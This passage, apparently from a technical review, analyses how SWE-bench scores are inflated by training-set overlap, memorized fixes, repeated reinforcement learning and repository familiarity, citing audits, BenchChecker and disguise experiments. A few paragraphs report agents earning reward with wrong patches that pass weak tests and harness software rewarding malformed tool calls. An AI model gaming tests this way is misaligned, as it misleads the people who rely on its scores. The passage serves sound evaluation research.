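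Liu and colleagues first looked for identical task identifiers. They found none, but they call this weak evidence because the datasets name their tasks differently. R2E-Gym uses the project and part of a commit hash, as in `pillow@5908ccc5`. Scale-SWE uses the owner, project and pull request number, as in `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103`. SWE-bench uses the same three parts but formats them differently, as in `pallets__flask-5014`. If Scale-SWE contained the Django task from the earlier sections, its name would be something like `django_django_pr11999`, and a search for `django__django-11999` would miss it even if the gold patch was identical.

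Liu and colleagues say that no identifier from any of the three sources could match one from SWE-bench. That seems too strong for SWE-rebench, because their paper includes tasks from it whose identifiers, such as `azure__walinuxagent-951`, follow SWE-bench's pattern exactly. Finding no matches for SWE-rebench is therefore some evidence that its tasks don't overlap with SWE-bench's.

Liu and colleagues rely on the second check, which compared repositories. A project's name is easier to match across datasets than a task's identifier, and it can still be matched when a model has rewritten the issue text, as their own pipeline did for 1,233 of the 7,500 tasks. They also point out that familiarity with a codebase could carry over to the benchmark at the repository level.

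Of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, only Flask, a framework for building websites, appeared in any of the three sets. The main training set contained one Flask task, made from pull request 3684, and the control set contained another, made from pull request 3574. Neither is the Flask task in SWE-bench Verified. The third set had no tasks from the 12 repositories.

Liu and colleagues conclude that one training task in 7,500 can't plausibly affect the score, and the arithmetic supports this conclusion. They tested on 483 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and at most one of those 483 is from Flask. Even if the training task had helped the model solve a Flask task it would otherwise have failed, the score would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

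The source dataset of the two Flask tasks is not given, but it is most likely SWE-rebench V2. R2E-Gym names its tasks after commits, not pull requests, and both it and Scale-SWE have rules that should have removed Flask. The check is also reassuring about SWE-rebench V2, because at most two of the 3,552 different tasks that the main and control sets take from it come from SWE-bench's repositories.

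The check would let through a Django plugin, which uses Django constantly but has its own repository. Liu and colleagues also describe screening only against SWE-bench Verified, which they used to choose among versions of their model, and not against SWE-bench Pro, their final test. A repository check can't reveal overlap in task family or harness, and both were present. All the training tasks were software changes graded by tests, and they trained and tested the model in their own harness, Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus.

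### Four kinds of overlap with SWE-bench

Training sets with "none" under tasks in the table share no tasks with SWE-bench because they exclude whole repositories. The last column describes only each team's own experiments, since other developers can use the same tasks in a different harness.

| Training set | Tasks | Repositories | Construction recipe | Harness for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
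| SWE-Gym | None | None | Very close: SWE-bench's own extraction and validation scripts | Same: OpenHands for both, or Moatless Tools for both |
| SWE-smith | None | None | Partly shared: issue text and tests, but mostly artificial bugs | Same: SWE-agent |
| R2E-Gym, full set | Possible | Yes: 3,557 of 8,135 tasks | Partly shared: real commits and tests, but model-written issues | Not used for the main training experiments |
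| R2E-Gym, reduced set | None | None | As for the full set | Same: simplified OpenHands |
| SWE-rebench | No exclusion among the listed filters | No exclusion among the listed filters | Close: automated version of SWE-bench's procedure, with quality labels learned from SWE-bench Verified | Depends on the developer who trains on it |
| SWE-rebench V2 | No exclusion among the listed filters | No exclusion among the listed filters; probably the source of Arctic-SWE's Flask tasks | Close: similar procedure in 20 languages, with a rubric from SWE-bench Verified | Depends on the developer who trains on it |
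| Scale-SWE | None | None | Partly shared: real pull requests and SWE-bench's test protocol, with model-written tests and issues | Same: OpenHands |
| Arctic-SWE's pooled set | No shared identifiers | One Flask task in 7,500 | Mixture of R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | Same: Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus |

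## Training on the exact evaluation tasks

Leaving out SWE-bench's 12 repositories keeps the benchmark's tasks out of a training set, but the model's pretraining data, which covers much of the public web, may already include them. Benchmark tasks can also end up in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts them repeatedly.

### Reading the fix and practising the task

A model can learn the fix for `django__django-11999` from the ticket, the merged change, or a copy of Django made after the merge, which contains the corrected lines but doesn't mark them as a bug fix. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models, for SWE-bench Verified's gold patches. They found all 12 of the benchmark's repositories and 78.9% of the patches.

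A model that has read these texts may be able to write the corrected lines, or supply details of the fix that the issue leaves out. It has had no practice finding the right file, running tests or submitting a patch.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. After enough rounds on one task, the model can reliably earn the reward for it, even though the training never shows it the gold patch.

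An agent may earn the reward without fixing the bug. When Liu and colleagues prepared the data for Arctic-SWE, they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks. On 5,351 of them (30%), a wrong patch passed all the tests. They then trained two agents on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter tests. By update 250, the agent trained with the original tests had solved 40.9% of the tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the other agent. But its best score on SWE-bench Verified up to update 350 was 55.5%, while the agent trained with the stricter tests had reached 59.1% by update 200.

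A model also has to succeed at a task at least once to learn from practicing it, whereas it can learn from reading an answer that it would never have found on its own.

### Over a thousand attempts at each task

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how strong the effect of repetition can be. They ran it to test their training software, not to study contamination. They reasoned that a setup that can't memorize a few solvable tasks won't learn much from thousands of harder ones.

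They took 160 R2E-Gym tasks that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had solved at least once in four attempts, and trained it on nothing else. Each update used 32 tasks with five attempts at each, so five updates made one pass through the set. The run lasted about 230 passes, or

230 passes × 5 attempts = 1,150 attempts per task

Training runs with two public setups, SkyRL and Prime-RL, reached a success rate of about 70% on these tasks and then became unstable. The Prime-RL run had collapsed by the eleventh pass. One cause was that software around the model repaired malformed tool calls, so the model earned rewards for output that should have failed. Liu and colleagues gave such attempts a reward of zero, which eventually raised the success rate to a peak of 87.3%. They then fixed mismatches between the program that ran the attempts and the program that updated the weights. With both changes,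 the success rate averaged 93.0% over passes 100 to 150 and 95.8% over passes 200 to 230.

Their explanation of the plateaus is a simple model of learning and forgetting. Let *q* be the success rate, *g* the rate at which the model acquires tasks it can't yet do, and *d* the rate at which it loses tasks it can do. Over training updates *u*,

dq/du = g(1 − q) − d·q

The success rate settles where gains and losses balance, at q = g/(g + d). A plateau of 70% means the model learns about 2.3 times as fast as it forgets, and a plateau of 95.8% means it learns about 23 times as fast.

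The 95.8% score is close to the most that repetition could achieve, because the model could already solve every task some of the time, attempted each one over a thousand times in training, and was scored with the same tests in the same harness. On a public benchmark, some tasks would be out of reach. Suppose a model resolves 47% of the tasks on an average attempt, can sometimes solve 70% of them, and never solves the rest. If repetition were as effective on the tasks it can solve, its score would rise to 0.70 × 95.8% ≈ 67%, a gain of 20 points.

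Even that gain wouldn't all be inflation, the part of a score that would vanish on equally hard tasks the model hadn't practised. Some of it was probably general improvement, such as better-formed tool calls, but the experiment reports success only on the practised tasks. In another run, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks, with an average of about 12 attempts per task, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

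The benefit of repetition can also fade. In their run on 7,500 tasks, Liu and colleagues stopped training on a task once the agent had solved it eight times out of eight, and later retested a sample of these tasks. The small model's success rate on them fell from about 95% at update 350 to 85% at update 500, whereas a 9-billion-parameter model's stayed at about 97%. The small model's score on SWE-bench Verified was also falling around that time, so its decline wasn't limited to the practised tasks.

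### What OpenAI's probing recovered

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for signs that models had seen its tasks in training. For every task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identifier, the issue text, the gold patch and the tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

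Gemini 3 Flash's example is the most convincing of these, because the model produced the corrected line from little more than an identifier. GPT-5.2's example concerns an issue about Django querying its database when a login has no username. Given part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition at the top of the method, while the gold patch puts it a few lines down, after Django has checked whether the username arrived under another name. At the top, the condition could lock out everyone on a site where people log in with an email address.

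Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the gold patch deletes from Astropy, an astronomy library. Any copy of Astropy from before the fix contains them, including the copy an agent receives at the start of the task. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on the fix.

The audit also doesn't measure how much memory raised any model's score. A model may reveal a patch under 15 turns of questioning and still not use it during an ordinary attempt. The best available basis for an estimate is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explained all 31, it added 6.2 points to the score. The actual effect could be smaller, because OpenAI describes the model's reasoning on only one of those tasks, the one that required the `edit_only` parameter. It could also be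 larger, because memory may have helped on ordinary tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score partly because a gain of a few points near the top could reflect more exposure to the benchmark and no improvement in skill. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of the remaining tasks had tests that an agent could pass only by knowing details missing from the issue. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

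### Scores after removing the tasks a model may have seen

BenchChecker tries to measure the effect. It sorts a benchmark's tasks by whether the model's training data probably included their fixes, then compares the model's scores on the two groups. It needs only the model's text output, the public history of each repository and the model's training data cutoff date.

The first step tests whether the model trained on the repository. BenchChecker finds snippets that recur in the repository and contain a rare word that the preceding code doesn't give away. It shows the model the preceding code and counts how often the model produces the word. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability P₀, the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* tries is

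p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

With P₀ = 0.1, for example, six hits in 20 tries would happen by luck about 1% of the time. (In practice, BenchChecker gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.)

The second step checks whether the gold patch was still in the repository's code when the model's training data ended. BenchChecker compares the patch with the corresponding code at that date. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the code from that date into the buggy version and runs the task's tests. Wu, He and colleagues tried the whole procedure on three open models whose training data they could inspect. For StarCoder2, one of the three, it flagged 97.9% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and 9.0% of the clean ones.

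"Seen" therefore means that the fix was available in code the model probably trained on. BenchChecker doesn't test whether the model remembers the fix. All the repositories passed the first step for every closed model in the study, so for those models the second step alone determined which tasks counted as seen.

Wu, He and colleagues applied this to the ten leading submissions on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025. Of the 500 tasks, 174 remained for most submissions and 149 for those using GPT-5. All ten scores fell, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points (5.2% to 11.8% of their original values).

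But the filter also makes the benchmark harder. It keeps 57 of the 194 tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes (29%), 91 of the 261 expected to take 15 minutes to an hour (35%), and 25 of the 42 expected to take one to four hours (60%). Agents do much worse on the longer tasks, so scores would fall even if memorization had no effect on them.

The published counts are enough to correct for this. The best submission, which ran the model Doubao-Seed in the TRAE harness, resolved 48 of the 57 shortest remaining tasks, 73 of the next 91, 9 of the next 25, and failed the one remaining task of over four hours. Applying these rates to the original mix gives

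(194 × 48/57 + 261 × 73/91 + 42 × 9/25 + 3 × 0) / 500 ≈ 77.6%

The table gives the same calculation for four of the ten submissions.

| Harness and model | All 500 tasks | After filtering | After filtering, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| EPAM, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

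Across all ten submissions, the average drop shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.3, so about half of the apparent effect of contamination comes from the harder mix of tasks. The remaining drop is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 3.5 points for a score of 70% on 174 tasks. The ten submissions also attempted largely the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. The paper's headline result, a drop of more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours, is based on at most 25 tasks.

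The "unseen" tasks in the comparison are mostly old ones whose fixes somebody later rewrote or removed, because most of the benchmark's fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all the leading models have training data from 2024 or later. Code that needs rewriting may be harder to repair in the first place, even within one difficulty band, which would make contamination look worse than it is. The models may also have read the original fixes in older copies of the code or in issue discussions, neither of which BenchChecker examines, and this would make contamination look milder. `django__django-11999` could be such a case, since a later ticket traced a new bug to its fix.

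Older models' scores fell more. The best submission using GPT-4, which was released in 2023, dropped from 22.4% to 12.9%, and correcting for difficulty raises it only to 15.0%. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better and rely less on memory. They may be right, but a weak model's score would also fall more if the remaining tasks were harder in ways that the difficulty bands miss.

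Agents often fail on a task even when the model has seen its fix. All ten submissions failed on 30 of the seen tasks, in 16 cases mainly because the agents didn't locate the bug. In another eight, they repaired only some of the places that needed changing. On `django__django-14792`, the gold patch changes one line in a function that returns a time zone's name, but TRAE with Doubao-Seed rewrote a function in Django's code for PostgreSQL, a database system. Issues seldom name the faulty function, so an agent can have memorized the right line and still edit the wrong file. However, BenchChecker doesn't test recall, so the models may not have remembered some of these fixes.

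### Old tasks and fresh tasks

A task written after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. Badertdinov and colleagues used their SWE-rebench pipeline to build a benchmark of issues from 2025, then tested seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on the new benchmark's tasks from March and April. They ran each model five times with the same simple harness and prompts.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Fresh score as a share of Verified score |
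|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, and the strongest lost 18.4 points. Badertdinov and colleagues say only that contamination might have inflated some of the older scores. They are right to be careful, because an automatic pipeline collected the fresh tasks without the human screening used for SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unclear or impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

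To keep tasks manageable, the fresh benchmark excludes those that a model had rated as difficult and those whose fixes touched more than three files or ran longer than 500 words. This makes an extreme difference in difficulty less likely, but it doesn't show that the two benchmarks are equally hard. The fresh benchmark also draws on 169 repositories and SWE-bench Verified on 12, so a model that is good at Django but has memorized none of SWE-bench Verified's fixes would still score higher on SWE-bench Verified.

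Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is more informative, because any difference in difficulty between the sets of tasks affects both versions. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scored 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks from March and April, a difference well within the noise. The update may have made the model better at SWE-bench Verified but not at fixing bugs in general. The fresh tasks from January make this less clear, because the March version led on them by 2.6 points, 21.7% to 19.1%. Even if the update helped mainly on SWE-bench Verified, the cause could be extra training on similar tasks or on the same repositories, without any exposure to the test tasks themselves.

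### How reinforcement learning can bring out memorized answers

Exposure to test problems in pretraining can also combine with reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models were recalling test problems from pretraining.

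When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer for 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. Qwen was almost certainly trained on MATH-500 problems, since it could complete about half of them but none of the newer ones.

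Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained both model families with several kinds of reward. Random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama or made it worse. Random rewards carry no information about the right answer, so the training can't have taught the model any mathematics. Part of the gain came about because the model did worse when its input was in a chat format, and training largely removed that handicap.

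To rule out memorization, they generated new arithmetic problems with five and ten steps. On these, reinforcement learning with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model beyond its best result in 16 tries before this training. Random rewards no longer gave reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance.

Random rewards can affect a model because the training method discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% up or down in one update. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, while the lower one still pushes the probability back up. The net effect is to raise the probability of tokens that were already likely, and a memorized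 answer consists largely of such tokens.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a Qwen model trained with such rewards. During training, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. This did not happen with Llama. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. Their evidence is partly circular, because they classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think this small gain may come from better formatting.

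Removing SWE-bench tasks from a coding agent's reinforcement learning data may therefore not be enough. If the model read the fixes in pretraining, practice on other tasks could make it better at recalling them. Neither study tested coding agents, though, and the effect may be weaker for them because an agent still has to find the right file and make the edit to use a memorized fix, while a memorized answer to a MATH-500 problem can be a single number.

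## Training on the same source repositories

Training on other Django issues can teach an agent where to find things in Django's code. This can help it make fixes of a few lines, such as the one for `django__django-11999`, where much of the work is finding the right file.

Agents often fail while searching for the relevant code. *SWE-smith* reports that 53% of its 32-billion-parameter model's failures came when it reached a limit on steps or cost, often before it had edited any source code. More than a quarter of the model's attempts included at least ten commands of the same type in a row, mostly to view another part of a file, and 89% of those attempts failed. An agent that already knows the codebase can skip some of this searching.

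Some of that knowledge comes from pretraining on public code, and some can come from agent training in the repository itself. Researchers have tested the effect of agent training directly, by giving an agent extra practice in one repository. They have had to infer the effect of pretraining from the behaviour of finished models whose training data they can't inspect.

### How much one repository can move the score

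Knowing a repository matters more when a benchmark takes many of its tasks from it. Brand and Denain found that five projects dominate SWE-bench Verified (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn), while the five smallest repositories together supply only about 8% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues count 231 tasks (46.2%) from Django, 75 (15.0%) from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, and 44 (8.8%) from Sphinx, a documentation tool.

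If w_r is repository r's share of the tasks, and g_r is the number of points an agent gains on that repository's tasks, the whole score rises by

Σ w_r · g_r, summed over the repositories

A 10-point gain on Django alone therefore adds 4.6 points to the benchmark score. The same gain adds 1.5 points if it is on SymPy, 0.9 if it is on Sphinx, and about 0.8 if it is on all five of the smallest repositories.

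The repositories are also old and popular. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some go back 12 years. Brand and Denain expect models to have learned these projects' architecture and style in training, which would make the benchmark easier than private code of similar complexity.

### Extra practice in SymPy

*SWE-smith* tested the effect of training on tasks from a single repository, SymPy. A program inserted bugs into a copy of the code from just before 1 January 2022, creating 1,276 practice tasks. A teacher model's attempts at these tasks yielded 700 trajectories for training. The test used the 22 SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified created after that date, so the practice code can't have contained their fixes.

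They made two comparisons:

- **A 7-billion-parameter model.** Two copies of the same base model each trained on 700 trajectories. The copy that trained on 100 other repositories resolved 13.6% of the SymPy tasks, and the copy that trained only on SymPy resolved 21.2%.
- **A 32-billion-parameter model.** This model had already trained on 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories, none from SymPy. It resolved 33.3% of the tasks, and 42.4% after training on the 700 SymPy trajectories as well.

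The smaller model's result is better controlled because both copies had the same amount of training. The larger model was trained on 700 extra trajectories, and the team didn't train another copy on as many extra trajectories from other projects, so some of the larger model's gain could come from additional training of any kind.

Both results come from only 22 tasks. In a single run, each success would add 4.5 points, so a score of 21.2% would be impossible. All four percentages are consistent with three runs, or 66 attempts. If there were three runs, SymPy practice would have raised the smaller model's successes from 9 to 14 and the larger model's from 22 to 28, or about two more tasks per run. Even if the 66 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger, so each gain is only slightly larger than its standard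 error.

The attempts aren't independent either. The trained models ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated runs similar, and both models faced the same 22 tasks. The experiment makes it plausible that practice on SymPy helps, but it provides little evidence of how much. If the gains of 7.6 and 9.1 points held for all 75 SymPy tasks, they would add 1.1 and 1.4 points to a SWE-bench Verified score.

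Working on artificial bugs is a thorough way to learn a codebase. In a separate case study, the team had a language model put 267 bugs into Flask, another of SWE-bench's repositories. Generating them took 23 minutes and cost $2.47. Together, the bugs broke 422 of Flask's 474 tests (89%), whereas SWE-bench's 11 Flask tasks involve failures in only 15 of 207 tests (7%). Maintainers of a good project rarely merge code that breaks existing tests, so real issues leave most of the tested behaviour intact.

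### Few repositories or many

*SWE-smith* also reports an experiment that varied the number of repositories while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The team trained each model on 700 trajectories drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, which is about 175 trajectories per repository with 4 repositories and 7 with 100.

Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training repositories, so going from 50 repositories to 100 should help about as much as going from 4 to 8. None of the training repositories were in SWE-bench, so the likely explanation is that training on more projects forces a model to learn more general habits instead of ones that suit only a few projects.

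In the SymPy experiment, all 700 trajectories came from one project. The model did better on that project's tasks, but the team reports slightly lower performance on others. Whether narrow or broad training looks better therefore depends on which repositories are in the test.

### Specialists in Django, SymPy and Sphinx

Shen and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment. They wanted to show that a company could cheaply train an agent for its own private code, and used three SWE-bench repositories as stand-ins because these came with test tasks.

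Their method, SERA, needs no tests to create training data. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen function and a vague prompt saying that it has some type of bug, and makes a change, P₁. The teacher then writes a pull request description for that change. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change, which gives P₂. The score for the second attempt is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear:

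r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Each specialist is Qwen 3-32B, an open model, trained on 8,000 trajectories from one repository. Of these, 3,000 were second attempts with r of at least 0.5, and 5,000 were first attempts. The comparison model was trained on 10,000 trajectories from projects outside SWE-bench. The table gives resolve rates averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Django (231 tasks) | SymPy (75 tasks) |
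|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trajectories from other projects | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| 8,000 from the tested repository, no length filter | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| 8,000 from the tested repository, long patches removed | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| 4,000 from Django and 4,000 from SymPy | 50.1% | 46.2% |

In the headline results, which have long patches removed, the specialists lead the general model by 6.6 points on Django and 2.2 on SymPy. But Shen and colleagues tried several filters for each repository and reported the one that scored best on the same tasks they used for the final comparison, which favours the specialists. Without the filter, the Django specialist still leads by 4.3 points, but the SymPy specialist falls 2.2 points behind the general model.

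The Django result is fairly solid. It holds with and without the filter, and even when half the data come from SymPy. When Shen and colleagues mixed Django trajectories with general ones, models did better as the Django share rose. With only Django data, the student matched its teacher's 51.2% after about 8,000 trajectories, whereas with general data it still fell short of that score after 16,000. They list a 4.3-point advantage for specialized data among their most reliable findings, but the match with the teacher among their least reliable.

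For SymPy, the effect is positive or negative depending on the filter, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the smaller SymPy experiment. The Sphinx specialist scored 37.1%, below its teacher's 43.5%, and there is no general model to compare it with.

A gain of 4.3 to 6.6 points on the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified would raise the overall score by about 2 to 3 points if performance on the other repositories stayed the same.

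Some of the gain may be instance-level contamination. Shen and colleagues generated data from five evenly spaced copies of each repository, covering the period from its earliest test task to its latest. A later copy of Django should contain the fixes to earlier test tasks as ordinary code. For example, the benchmark has Django tasks much later than `django__django-11999`, so the last copy should include that fix or whatever replaced it. A teacher model that opened the relevant file could have displayed the fix in a training trajectory. Shen and colleagues say the training data contain no information about the test issues or their solutions. The practice tasks did start from random functions and did not use the test issues, but this would not remove earlier fixes from the repository copies.

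The SymPy experiment avoids this problem with its cutoff date, but the cutoff is also why it has only 22 test tasks.

Both experiments trained agents by fine-tuning them on a teacher's trajectories rather than by reinforcement learning. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the base models had probably also read Django and SymPy in pretraining. The results therefore measure what practice adds when a model already knows something about the code. The gain in a private codebase could be larger or smaller.

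### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

Companies that sell language models seldom disclose which repositories they used for agent training. When one of these models can easily navigate Django's code, pretraining is the most likely reason, but agent training on Django could have contributed. The remaining studies measure the combined effect of both.

Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the file to fix. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the files in the gold patch.

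The study used SWE-bench Verified, 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 newer issues from the same repositories, and 245 issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The last column of the table leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements.

| Source of the issues | Range across models | Average | Average without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
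| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular projects | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

These figures come from the paper's bar charts, which don't agree with its text. The text gives 50 to 68% for the newer issues, and the abstract gives a maximum of 53% for the outside projects. By those numbers, models are clearly better at SWE-bench's repositories even on new issues, but the charts show no advantage there. The charts are probably right, since they give a value for every model and the separate chart for issues without paths has the same pattern.

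Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's repositories. The charts support only the first conclusion. If general knowledge of Django, SymPy and the other projects explained the high scores, it should also have helped with newer issues in those projects. But accuracy is 17 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, and about the same as on projects outside the benchmark.

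A second test gives similar results. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight of the models to rewrite them from the issue text and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the real fixed code. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on outside projects. The averages across the eight models were 16.8%, 9.9% and 8.1%. Overlap was slightly higher on newer issues from SWE-bench's repositories than on outside projects, but most of the difference was again between old and new issues. Liang and colleagues say that the models memorized the benchmark's solutions and didn't develop a general familiarity with its repositories.

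A modest repository effect could still exist. With 217 and 245 tasks, the standard error of the difference for one model is nearly 5 points. The newer issues may also be harder to place for reasons unrelated to training. Most of them postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily the models' training data, so models could have seen some of their fixes.

High accuracy on this test doesn't prove that a model memorized the tasks either. Ouwerkerk's issue title contains the method name `get_FOO_display()`, and anyone who knows Django well could name the file that generates the method without having read the issue.

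### New tasks from SWE-bench's repositories

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared attempts at complete repairs, not just at finding the right file. Its benchmark has 1,319 issues from 93 Python repositories, dating from January 2024 to April 2025. Under the same settings, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the new ones.

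Eight of the 93 repositories are also in SWE-bench. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from those eight and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from the other repositories. Zhang and colleagues take this 4.07-point gap as evidence that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench. Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks, so there may be a small error in the counts.

The standard error of that gap is

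√(0.2296 × 0.7704 / 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 / 1,103) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage at all and also with a sizeable one. The real uncertainty is wider, because tasks from one repository tend to be easy or hard together and there are only eight repositories in the smaller group.

The comparison could also understate the effect of familiarity. The SWE-bench repositories average 744 files and 223,000 lines of code, against 383 files and 68,000 lines for the others, and the agent generally did worse in larger repositories. It still did slightly better in the SWE-bench repositories, which suggests that something was helping it. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the fixes in each group, which also strongly affects the agent's success rate. The agent resolved 48% of tasks whose gold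 patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch spanned more than 100 lines or at least three files.

Fix size probably also explains much of the fall from 43.20%. The average patch in SWE-bench Verified is about 14 lines long, calculated from Brand and Denain's averages for each difficulty level. In the new benchmark, the average is 103 lines and the median is 24. Most of the fall, from 43.20% to 22.96%, occurs within SWE-bench's own repositories, so familiarity with the repositories can't explain that part. Memorized fixes could explain it, but the agent did about equally well on issues from early 2024 and early 2025, even though the model, released in February 2025, was more likely to have trained on fixes to the older issues.

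### Disguising a repository the model knows

Differences in difficulty always complicate comparisons between repositories. Chen and colleagues instead kept the tasks the same and changed the appearance of the code, using a system they call SchrodingerRepo.

Researchers first tested recall. They split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from general to specific, along with the task's identifier but without access to the repository. After each answer, they checked whether it contained details that weren't in the prompt. They judged that every model showed clear evidence of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks. Every model also recalled details of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of them.

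The 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Knowing the repository could be enough to do that, as in the file-finding test. The 18% figure is better evidence of exposure to the tasks themselves.

They then applied four disguises:

- **Rewording the issue.** One language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that nothing essential has gone missing.
- **Renaming.** The system replaces the repository's own names for files, modules, classes and functions. It splits names into words and replaces each word consistently, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` also get `Ledger`. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. The real code doesn't change, because a translator converts everything the agent reads and writes.
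- **Reordering.** Functions and methods move to different places within the same file, wherever this doesn't affect how the code runs.
- **Rewriting code near the fix.** An agent replaces the code around the bug with code that behaves the same way. The system discards any version that breaks a working test or happens to fix the bug.

The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. All the agents ran in the mini-swe-agent harness, and each disguised score is an average over three disguises of every task.

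| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 42.3% |

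With all four disguises, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest fall, Gemini's, isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

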